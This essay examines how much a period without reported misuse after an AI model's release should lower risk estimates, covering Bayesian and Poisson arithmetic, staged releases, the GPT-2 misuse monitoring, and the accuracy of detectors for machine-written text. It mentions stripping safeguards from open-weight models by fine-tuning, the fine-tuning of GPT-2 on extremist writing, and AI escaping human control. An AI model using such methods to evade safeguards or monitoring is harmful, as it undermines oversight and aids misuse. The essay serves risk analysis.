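# What a quiet period after an AI capability release tells us about risk

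## The argument from quiet and the terms it needs

A capability release makes an AI model, or a new ability of a model, available to people outside the company that developed it. Before a powerful model is released, people who study its risks often warn that criminals, propagandists or terrorists will misuse it. Sometimes a quiet period follows, meaning months with few or no public reports of misuse. Some people take the quiet as proof that the warnings were overblown, and others give it no weight at all. The disagreement matters because developers and governments decide how to handle the next model partly by looking at how the last release went.

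The case for lowering the estimate of risk begins with informed people warning that serious misuse was likely enough to justify delay, restrictions or new law. The model was released anyway. Millions of people got it, presumably including some who wished to do harm, and little harm came to light. On this argument, the estimate was too high, and the next warning deserves less weight than the last because it comes from the same people using the same methods. Repetition strengthens the argument, since one quiet release could be luck but five in a row are harder to explain that way. It is also fair to complain that someone who treats every incident as confirmation and every quiet year as irrelevant holds a view that no experience could correct.

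Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, gave a short version of the argument to a panel of AI experts at The New York Times' *DealBook Summit* (2024). Roose spoke of a "crying wolf problem" among AI safety advocates, saying people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". That describes how an audience reacts, and the audience could be wrong. Others have made the argument themselves, some of them when deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio and video) failed to upend the 2024 elections. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, noted in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the fears around OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 "came and went", though by October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert was nervous about a similar claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities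 overhyped?* (2026) describes skeptics who compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had called its model dangerous because of its hacking skills, yet GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched uneventfully.

### What the warnings claimed

Defenders of the warnings point out that many of the supposed false alarms were proposals rather than forecasts. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so that forecast cannot fail before 2043. Urging caution once models reach some level of capability is not a prediction of disaster at that level, just as setting a speed limit is not a prediction that every speeding driver will crash.

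Katja Grace gives the arithmetic behind this reply in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as ninety-nine false alarms to stop one real attack. In general, if a warning does harm C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth giving whenever the probability of the loss is above C/L. Most warnings about very bad events should therefore come to nothing, even when the person giving them judges the odds correctly. Ten unrelated warnings, each about a 5 percent risk, will all fail to come true about 60 percent of the time.

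Grace does not want this to excuse an unlimited number of failed alarms, and proposes that people collect and score track records of predictions. A reader of the essay raised another problem, similar to the one Roose described. The shepherd may accept a hundred-to-one ratio while the neighbors, who have less to lose, accept only ten to one. The neighbors will then stop coming well before the shepherd should stop calling.

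The defenders' reply has a limit, because a proposal implies a forecast even if it doesn't state one. The more burdensome a rule is, the more likely the harm has to be to justify it, and a quiet period can count against that implied probability. Defenders concede that some proposed thresholds were too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, recommended outside audits, strict security and a commitment to pause or withdraw models that developers could not show to be trustworthy. The recommendations covered models trained using at least 10^23 arithmetic operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, Meta's Llama 2-70B, which anyone could download, had already passed that threshold. The Future Society had not predicted a catastrophe at that scale, but it still set the threshold too low, and the absence of any catastrophe from models of that size is a good reason to think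 so.

### Whether silence is evidence at all

At the other extreme, some writers seem to give quiet no weight. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) grant in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of freely downloadable models, but they write that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

Taken literally, this is too strong. Incidents are more likely if a model is dangerous than if it is harmless, so a period without incidents is at least weak evidence that the model is harmless, unless it is too early to expect an incident even from a dangerous model. Anyone who would raise their estimate of the risk after an attack must lower it, if only slightly, after a period in which an attack could have come to light and did not. A week without a biological attack is almost no evidence about a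 new model, because such attacks are very rare and take a long time to prepare. A year without any rise in email fraud, after the release of a model that writes excellent fraudulent emails, would be much stronger evidence.

The reasons Özcan and colleagues give are more convincing. They argue that capabilities advance quickly and that, with so little tracking or evaluation in advance, people may learn that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused it. This gives us reason to expect quiet even when the danger is real, which makes quiet weak evidence of safety. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that quiet is no evidence, and weak evidence may still be a poor basis for a release that nobody can undo.

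AI capabilities change fast, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess, so governments have to decide whether to act before the evidence is complete. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A quiet period does not resolve the dilemma by itself, since the risk may be low or the evidence may not have arrived yet.

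It also matters which harm has been quiet. Drawing on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI in scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery was well documented, and that criminal and state-linked hackers were actively using it. They also found real cases of AI-driven manipulation, but not widespread ones. For biological weapons, the evidence came from tests by several developers, who added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come and offers nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. So a period can be quiet for terrorism even when fraud using the same generation of models is well documented. A period with a large amount of ordinary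 crime would still count as quiet under Roose's phrase about not ending the world.

### How a model reaches its users

What outsiders can learn from a quiet period depends on how the model was released. A hosted model runs only on its developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can log them, scan them for signs of misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Özcan and colleagues stress that such a release cannot be undone, because copies circulate indefinitely, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new data. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce. Bengio and colleagues add that people can run these models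 outside any monitored environment, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace.

A developer that reports no misuse of its hosted model was at least able to look for it. Nobody can observe the use of an open-weight model in the same way, so investigators depend on evidence from elsewhere, such as criminal forums, leaked chat logs and interviews.

In a staged release, a developer tries to learn from quiet by publishing weaker versions first, or giving access to a few users first, and watching for problems before going further. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps of increasing size during 2019, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before any wider release. Each step is informative only if someone is watching closely enough to notice trouble. If the last step is to publish the weights, the developer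 cannot undo it, whatever later evidence shows.

### Three questions about misuse

Reports of misuse are only one kind of evidence about risk. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence by whether it addresses plausibility, performance or observed use.

Plausibility is whether a system can do a given harmful thing even once. Researchers usually test this by red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and try to get the harmful result. They can do this before release. A negative result is never quite final, because a better prompt or an added tool might have succeeded.

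Performance means how reliably and cheaply the system does a task, and how much better it does it than the tools an attacker already has. Researchers assess it with benchmarks, experiments and cost models. Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. A propagandist could apparently use such letters to fake a wave of public feeling.

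Observed use concerns whether people misuse a system in practice. The evidence comes from developers who monitor their own services, journalists and other outside investigators, and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry want to know who misuses the system, for what exactly, and how often.

A quiet period is direct evidence only about observed use. Even if nobody ever catches a propagandist flooding legislators with AI letters, the experiment's result stands, and the offices would presumably still answer. Quiet can suggest that a model performs poorly if many people tried to misuse it and gave up, but that inference requires knowing that they tried, and usually nobody knows.

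Still, red-teaming and experiments miss things that only observed use can reveal, because researchers are often wrong about what attackers want. Goldstein and Sastry describe how US government analysts in the 1980s feared that if encryption source code became public, the Soviets would use it to break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing, including trade in child sexual abuse material. An analyst who watched only for Soviet break-ins would have recorded a long quiet period and missed the criminal use.

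Goldstein and Sastry also set out three limits on this sort of evidence. First, the data are incomplete because much misuse probably goes undetected, and they are also biased if the undetected cases differ from the detected ones (for example, by involving more skilled attackers). Second, learning from observed use raises an ethical problem, because someone releases the system and other people bear the consequences, often without any say in the decision. This objection holds even if the period turns out to be quiet, because nobody knew beforehand that it would. Third, what people did with one system may not carry over to later systems or later years. Groups that ignored earlier tools may take up new ones, and a new system may be useful for a crime that earlier systems could not help with.

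### Three conclusions that quiet might support

Suppose that a model has been available for a year and reports of misuse are few. Someone might conclude any of the following:

1. This model has done little harm so far.
2. This model is low-risk.
3. The next model is low-risk.

The claim about harm so far needs only one further premise, that most serious misuse would have come to light. That premise is often reasonable for hosted models with good monitoring and for harms with visible victims. It is less reasonable for open-weight models and for covert work such as espionage.

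Calling the model low-risk is a prediction about its future. A quiet year supports that prediction only if people who would misuse the model have had time to learn how, and if the quiet does not depend on safeguards that could lapse or be removed. The year must also be long enough for the harm in question to show up, and it may be too short for rare and severe events. For an open-weight model, the prediction also has to cover altered versions that do not exist yet.

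Projecting from a quiet period is most misleading when the claim is about the next model, because that is a different system. Experience with the last model is a fair guide if the next one is slightly better at the same tasks, but a poor guide if it can do something the last one could not. For example, a year of quiet after the release of a model that can only draft fraudulent emails would be weak evidence that a model able to break into the mail server is safe.

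People who make the crying-wolf argument often move from evidence about past harm to advice about the next model without defending that step. Their advice to trust the warners less is soundest when the warners gave a high probability to a specific harm by a specific date, the harm would have been visible, and their next warning applies the same reasoning to a similar model. A warner who gave a 5 percent chance, or who was warning about a later generation of models, has lost much less credibility.

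## How far zero incidents should move an estimate

With simple arithmetic, we can calculate how much a quiet year should reduce the credibility of someone who warned of harm, and how long a quiet period must last before we can draw any firm conclusion about a given kind of harm.

### Bayes' rule

Odds are a way of writing a probability as a ratio. If someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once some evidence has come in:

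odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is harmless. Suppose we start with a 20 percent probability that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. If a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of a quiet year and a harmless model is certain to have one, the ratio is 0.5. A quiet year then halves the odds to 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11 percent. If a dangerous model instead has a 98 percent chance of a quiet year, the probability falls only to 19.7 percent.

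The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people sometimes quote to dismiss a quiet period, can only mean that such evidence is usually weak. Nobody can measure how probable a quiet year would be if a new model were dangerous, so the strength of the evidence is partly a matter of judgment, and two careful people may use different likelihood ratios for the same year.

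Sober also insists on describing the evidence as fully as possible. A fossil halfway between two species favors the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one is at least slight evidence for separate ancestry. But a biologist who has found other fossils has to consider those too, and they may or may not favor separate ancestry. Similarly, "no mass-casualty attack" is an incomplete description of a year in which police also caught several people trying to plan one with a chatbot's help. An analyst who knows about the arrests has to include them, and the full record might raise the estimate even though no attack occurred.

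### The chance of a quiet year

To find the likelihood ratio, an analyst needs the probability of seeing no incidents at all. Suppose a dangerous model would lead to one reported incident a year on average. Divide the year into months and give each month a 1 in 12 chance of an incident. The chance of getting through all twelve without one is (11/12)^12, or 0.352. Dividing the year into days gives (364/365)^365, or 0.367. As the slices get thinner the answer settles at 0.368, which is 1 divided by the mathematical constant e (about 2.718). In general, if incidents arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is

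exp(−λT)

which means e raised to the power −λT. The product λT is the number of incidents to expect in that time. Statisticians call this the Poisson model.

If the expected rate is ten incidents a year, the chance of a quiet year is about 1 in 22,000. At one a year it is 0.37, and at one a decade it is 0.90. The table uses these figures for someone who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be harmless or to cause incidents at the rate shown.

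| Rate if the model is dangerous | Chance of one quiet year | Belief that it is dangerous after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | 0.00005 | 0.005% | almost zero |
| One a year | 0.37 | 27% | 0.7% |
| One a decade | 0.90 | 47.5% | 38% |
| One a century | 0.99 | 49.8% | 48.8% |

A year without incidents nearly refutes a forecast of ten incidents a year, but it is only weak evidence against a forecast of one a decade. So after the same year with the same model, warnings about mass email fraud could have proved wrong while warnings about biological weapons remain untested.

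Incidents can occur even if a new model is harmless. Criminals using older tools might already cause one incident a decade, and the worry is that the new model will raise that to two. The likelihood ratio then depends on the difference between the two rates. For one quiet year it is exp(−(0.2 − 0.1)), or about 0.90, the same as when comparing one incident a decade with none.

For these figures, λ has to be the rate of incidents that would come to light, since undetected ones don't interrupt the quiet, and T should leave out any early months when attackers were still learning to use the model. The Poisson model also assumes that incidents are independent. But crimes often come in bursts, because criminals copy what works. If ten incidents a year came in bursts of ten, with one burst a year on average, the chance of a quiet year would be 0.37 instead of 0.00005. The yearly average is the same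 in both cases, but a quiet year is much weaker evidence against harm that comes in bursts.

### The rule of three

Often people have no particular rate in mind and just want to know which rates a quiet period rules out. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would have made the observation less than 5 percent likely. Setting exp(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, or about 3, so the highest rate not rejected is about 3/T, a result known as the rule of three.

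At 95 percent confidence, one quiet year rules out only rates above about three incidents a year, and one quiet month rules out only rates above about 36 a year. Ruling out a rate of one a decade takes about thirty quiet years. After two quiet years, a prediction of one serious incident a year is probably wrong, but it isn't ruled out, because at that rate there is a 13.5 percent chance of two quiet years.

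The rule comes from medicine, where n patients take the place of T years. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit an example from James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A hospital gives a new agent to 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78 percent chance of no reactions in 167 patients. The hospital would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction before it could conclude that the new agent was safer.

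*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was growing quickly, and surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death or even a complication. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above 6 percent.

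The rule can also be misused in the other direction, by treating the limit of 3/T as an estimate. The limit is the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. One quiet year gives a limit of three attacks a year for almost any kind of attack, however implausible. Using the limit as an estimate because it seems cautious can also lead to understating a risk, as Winkler and colleagues show with the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate makes the test look less reliable than it probably is, so her chance of having the disorder comes out too low, at less than 2 percent. With the more realistic rate that Winkler and colleagues prefer, it is about 5 percent.

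*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining several worst-case limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose a year passes without any of five kinds of AI misuse. Applied to each kind separately, the rule allows up to three incidents a year, or fifteen in total. Applied to all five kinds together, it allows only three in total.

### Why the starting estimate matters

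A forecaster who wants an estimate instead of a limit has to say what they believed before the quiet began. Bayes' rule can handle a belief spread over every possible rate at once. A convenient way to describe such a belief is the gamma distribution, a curve with two settings, a and b. Its height at any rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. Roughly speaking, this is the belief of someone who has already watched for b years and counted a incidents. After a quiet period of T years, Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the curve at each rate by exp(−λT), the chance of quiet at that rate. The result is

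λ^(a−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ)

which is the same kind of curve with b + T in place of b. The mean has gone from a/b to a/(b+T).

Suppose two analysts both expect one incident a year. The first has counted ten incidents in ten years with similar technology, so a and b are both 10. The second is mostly guessing and sets both at 0.5. After one quiet year, the first analyst's estimate falls to 10/11, or 0.91 a year, and the second's falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Both updates are correct, and they differ because the first analyst had more evidence for the original forecast.

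A quiet period can substantially lower an estimate even for a rare harm, depending on why the harm is thought to be rare. One person may be sure that a model will lead to about one attack a century. Another may think there is a 99 percent chance that the model is useless to attackers and a 1 percent chance that it will lead to an average of one attack a year. Both expect 0.01 attacks a year. A quiet year gives the first person no reason to change their estimate, but it cuts the second person's 1 percent to about 0.4 percent, which lowers the number of attacks they expect by nearly two-thirds. Warnings of unlikely disasters would be easier to evaluate if the people making them said which kind of belief they held.

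No neutral starting point avoids the problem either. Statisticians have several standard "noninformative" priors (starting beliefs that are supposed to add nothing of their own), and the choice among them matters little in most studies but a great deal when there are zero events. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues found that priors of this type could put the 95 percent limit anywhere from almost zero to 1.8 percent. They preferred a prior based on what doctors know. They assumed that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95 percent chance that its risk was below 0.75 percent. The 167 patients without a reaction then lowered the expected risk from 0.15 percent to 0.022 percent, and the 95 percent limit from 0.75 percent to 0.11 percent.

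A new contrast agent can be compared with an old one, but people disagree about what to compare advanced AI with. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two rival comparisons for the risk of human extinction. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests starting near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded one of our ancestors about a dozen times and wiped out the older one each time, which suggests starting near 100 percent. A forecaster has to argue for one comparison over the other, because a few quiet years can't show which is right. Alexander is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he reads as arguing from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". Alexander writes that a forecaster who really knows nothing about a claim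 should give it 50 percent, and that anyone with a lower number should give a reason for it.

### The rising dose

Dan Geer (2015), a computer-security specialist, recalled a talk from 2008 about how the public responds to warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor". People say that "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now", and that every day without an attack makes one less likely. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander replies to this kind of reasoning with a story about a doctor.

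A patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, first to 250 mg and then to 500 mg, but the patient takes both doses with no ill effects. Thinking the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies.

The doctor warned that some dose would be dangerous and that nobody knew which, not that 100 mg would kill. Alexander does not count "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" as a failed prediction. He sees the same mistake in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for very large AI models. Opponents said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations, then 10^24, and had been wrong both times.

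Alexander gives a numerical example from the war in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine one new weapon after another, and some commentators concluded that people who feared Russian escalation had been proven wrong. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, one in which each new weapon brings a 2 percent chance that Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and one in which the chance is zero. Three weapons then arrive without a nuclear strike. The probability of that outcome is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.94, under the first theory and 1 under the second, so the odds move from 50–50 to only 48.5–51.5. Alexander claims no expertise on the war, and the 2 percent is only an illustration, but the arithmetic is correct and applies directly to the crying-wolf argument. If warners gave each of five AI releases a 2 percent chance of disaster, five quiet releases lower confidence in their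 theory from 50 percent to 47.5 percent. If they gave each release a 50 percent chance, confidence falls to 3 percent.

Alexander also asked whether the argument proves too much, and invented a pundit who warns before every election that a Republican victory will end in dictatorship. Suppose the pundit puts the chance at 90 percent and a listener puts it at almost zero. The listener decides that each of them is equally likely to be right and settles on 45 percent. After three such victories and no dictatorship, the listener should almost entirely stop believing the pundit's theory, because that record had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if the theory was right. The listener's estimate should fall to 0.09 percent. If the pundit had said 2 percent, the same record would have barely reduced the listener's belief in the theory.

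The pundit's case also differs from the doctor's because the doctor's risk rises with each trial. A higher dose is more dangerous than a lower one, just as an old man is more likely to die this year than last year. The chance of a dictatorship has no similar reason to rise from one election to the next. Each quiet trial is evidence about the next one if the risk is constant, but it is weaker evidence if the risk is rising, because the early trials mostly happened when the risk was low. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug because its power keeps growing, and says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't help terrorists or break into important systems.

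If a risk may be growing, the estimate of it can rise even after a quiet period. Suppose that under one theory the chance of a disaster is 0.5 percent in the first year and doubles every year after that, while under another it is always zero. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely expects a 0.25 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Three years without a disaster lower their belief in the doubling theory only from 50 to 49.1 percent, and under that theory the chance for the coming year is now 4 percent. Their estimate for the coming year is therefore about 2 percent, eight times what it was at the start. The quiet years were evidence of safety, but too weak to offset three doublings.

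Critics can fairly worry that this lets warners avoid ever updating. A constant risk of 2 percent per release is testable in principle, but by the rule of three it takes 150 quiet releases to reject it. A rising risk is even harder to test if the warner is free to revise the curve, because the steep part can always be moved to next year. If the warner commits to a curve in advance, quiet releases become evidence against it. Someone who says that the next five model generations carry risks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent implies a 49 percent chance that all five will be quiet. If they are, a listener who began with even odds between that curve and negligible risk should cut belief in the curve to about a third. A warner who then moves the same curve five generations into the future is making a new claim, and should explain what was wrong with the old one.

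The drug story also relies on the fact that any drug is toxic at some dose. It is reasonable to assume that AI in general also becomes dangerous at some level of capability, but much less reasonable to assume this of a narrow skill. A language model may never endanger civilization by getting better at writing emails, for example. Even where a dangerous level must exist, estimating how near it is takes other evidence. Alexander's argument shows that a record of quiet releases is a bad reason to ignore a warning, but not that the warning is right or that any particular precaution is worthwhile.

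### Catastrophes too rare to show up

A quiet period is least informative when most of the expected harm comes from an event that probably won't happen in any given year. In 2025, for example, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the harm from releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt guessed that release would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, averaged over all possible outcomes, than keeping equally capable models on their developers' servers behind good safeguards.

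Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt estimates that the models would raise the chance of such pandemics by somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year. A 0.1 percent chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a probability nearer 0.3 percent or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the figure quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people with at least slight competence would try. Greenblatt does not campaign against these releases, reasoning that open models help outside researchers reduce a danger Greenblatt considers larger, AI systems escaping human control.

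If the added chance of such a pandemic is 0.1 percent a year, 999 years in every 1,000 pass without one, so a quiet year is almost as likely as it would be if the models were harmless. Someone who gives even odds to Greenblatt's estimate and to no added deaths expects 50,000 added deaths a year. One quiet year should lower that figure by fewer than 100. Halving the odds on Greenblatt's estimate would take almost 700 quiet years, and ruling out the 0.1 percent by the rule of three would take 3,000.

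Smaller events, such as failed attempts, would show up sooner. If one serious attempt in a hundred leads to a pandemic, a pandemic risk of 0.1 percent a year implies one serious attempt every ten years. Ruling out even that rate would take thirty years without an attempt, so counting attempts is of limited help.

The best evidence from quiet in this debate is the history of terrorism, which long predates the models. Terrorists have long had cheap ways to do enormous damage and have seldom used them, which suggests that very few people want to kill as many others as possible. That record covers decades and many countries, so it deserves more weight than a quiet year or two after a release. Greenblatt accepts that the small number of would-be attackers lowers the risk substantially, but doubts that the number is small enough to rule out a few slightly competent attempts. Greenblatt adds that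 one famous attack might inspire others. If that is right, the attacks would come in a burst after a long quiet period.

Extinction raises a further problem because any surviving observers will find no extinction in their past. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that life's nearly four billion years on Earth therefore give a false sense of security about cosmic disasters, since observers would see such a record however common the disasters were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, claim that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. How much this matters is disputed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the formula exp(−λT) to humanity's 200,000 years and concluded that the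 natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Correcting for the survivors' viewpoint changed their limits by less than a factor of two in their simplest model, though the bias could be severe if intelligent observers always took a long and nearly fixed time to appear. Toby Crisford rejects the correction altogether in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. If someone plays Russian roulette with one of two guns, picked at random, where one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000, surviving a trigger pull should make them fairly confident that they hold the safer gun, even though they could not have drawn any conclusion if they had died. On either view, the long human record is not a guide to new dangers, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limit does not cover risks our ancestors never faced, such as biological warfare. The dispute is irrelevant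 to fraud, hacking and most other misuse of AI, because many people would survive to report it.

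## Detection gaps, from GPT-2 to today's open-weight models

The detection probability of an AI misuse incident is the chance that someone will notice it, link it to AI and make it public. It is high when a chatbot publicly insults a celebrity and low when a propagandist uses a model to polish an article. OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2 is a useful case because the company monitored for misuse, published what it saw and acknowledged which users it could not monitor.

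### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released its four sizes in stages: 124 million parameters (weights) that month, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks of each size before releasing the next. OpenAI also hoped that the public would learn to be more suspicious of what it read.

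Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, so OpenAI had no logs of how people used it and no accounts to close. It had to look for misuse from the outside.

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier is people with little skill or money, who may be motivated by ideology or just curious. The middle tier is competent programmers who could build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier is "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for a state.

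The team monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organized hate movements before, and talked to security experts and to policymakers in defense and intelligence. People on the forums did discuss misusing GPT-2, but the team attributed this to press coverage of the announcement, and the discussion had declined by the May release. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. A few stated explicit plans, but the team saw no clear sharing of malicious code and no sign that anyone could carry them out. Later, some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, again with no code or documentation. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

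Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that their findings did not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, and that top-tier groups are notoriously hard to monitor. They also mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Experimenting isn't misuse, but governments were evidently interested in the technology while OpenAI's forum monitoring found very little.

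The quiet period also mostly covered weaker models than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. By November, the smallest version had been public for nine months, but the 774-million-parameter version for only about three. OpenAI had not yet released the full version, so there was no record of its public use, though students at Brown University had published a similar model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so an outsider could have misused a copy that OpenAI never released.

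### What the partners found

OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognize GPT-2's writing after the model had been trained further. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied misuse more directly.

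Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who also ran the experiment with letters to legislators, and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. They first had each version continue a real New York Times article twenty times and picked the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75 percent, statistically similar to the real articles. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain had a script select the stories, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale. Some readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

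OpenAI took the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. That is a sensible argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, and it doesn't depend on anyone having watched the forums. But the scores measure only how convincing a story looks to a reader, and a model can become much more useful to a propagandist in other ways, such as by needing less supervision.

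The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist. Each model produced fairly consistent propaganda for its ideology. So by November OpenAI knew that the misuse was possible and that readers would find the text credible. The forums gave evidence only that few people were trying it.

OpenAI also built a detector that could recognize text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy, which is too low for searching the internet. If 100 of every 100,000 posts come from GPT-2, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both human and machine text, it will flag 95 of the machine-written posts and 4,995 of the human ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged posts will be machine-written. With 99.9 percent accuracy, about half would be. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to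 99.99 percent accuracy.

A detector can still help an investigator who already suspects a particular account. The Middlebury team tried one that missed most text from the fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. If it flags even 1 or 2 percent of an account's posts, the investigator has reason to suspect that a language model wrote some of them. This doesn't help with accounts that nobody suspects. Detection was also getting harder as the models improved. A simpler detector that OpenAI published in May was 88 percent accurate on the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74 percent accurate on the largest.

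### The follow-up in the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI repeated the exercise a year later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and included a section on misuse. Ariel Herbert-Voss, who had also worked on the GPT-2 report, conducted the threat analysis. The team had kept watching forums and chat groups where people discussed misinformation, malware and computer fraud. After the burst of discussion in spring 2019, it found fewer experiments and no successful deployments. Discussion of misuse had again risen and fallen with media coverage.

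This time the team also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. The analysts had seen no change since GPT-2's release in the kinds of operations that might benefit from language models. They suggested this was because nobody had convincingly shown these models to be much better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling what the models wrote were still at an early stage.

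Brown and colleagues concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skilled attackers was not immediate, but that "significant improvements in reliability could change this". They gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensible posts 99 percent of the time and nonsense the other 1 percent. Someone still has to read every post before it goes out, which limits how many the operator can publish. Without those errors, the operator could do without the reader. Brown and colleagues expected researchers to eventually build models consistent enough to interest malicious actors more.

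GPT-3 had already removed the need to train a model to imitate extremist writing. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), from the Middlebury center, reported that GPT-3 could do this after seeing a few posts or paragraphs in its prompt. With GPT-2, the same researchers had needed to collect a dataset and train the model on it.

### How much the quiet was worth

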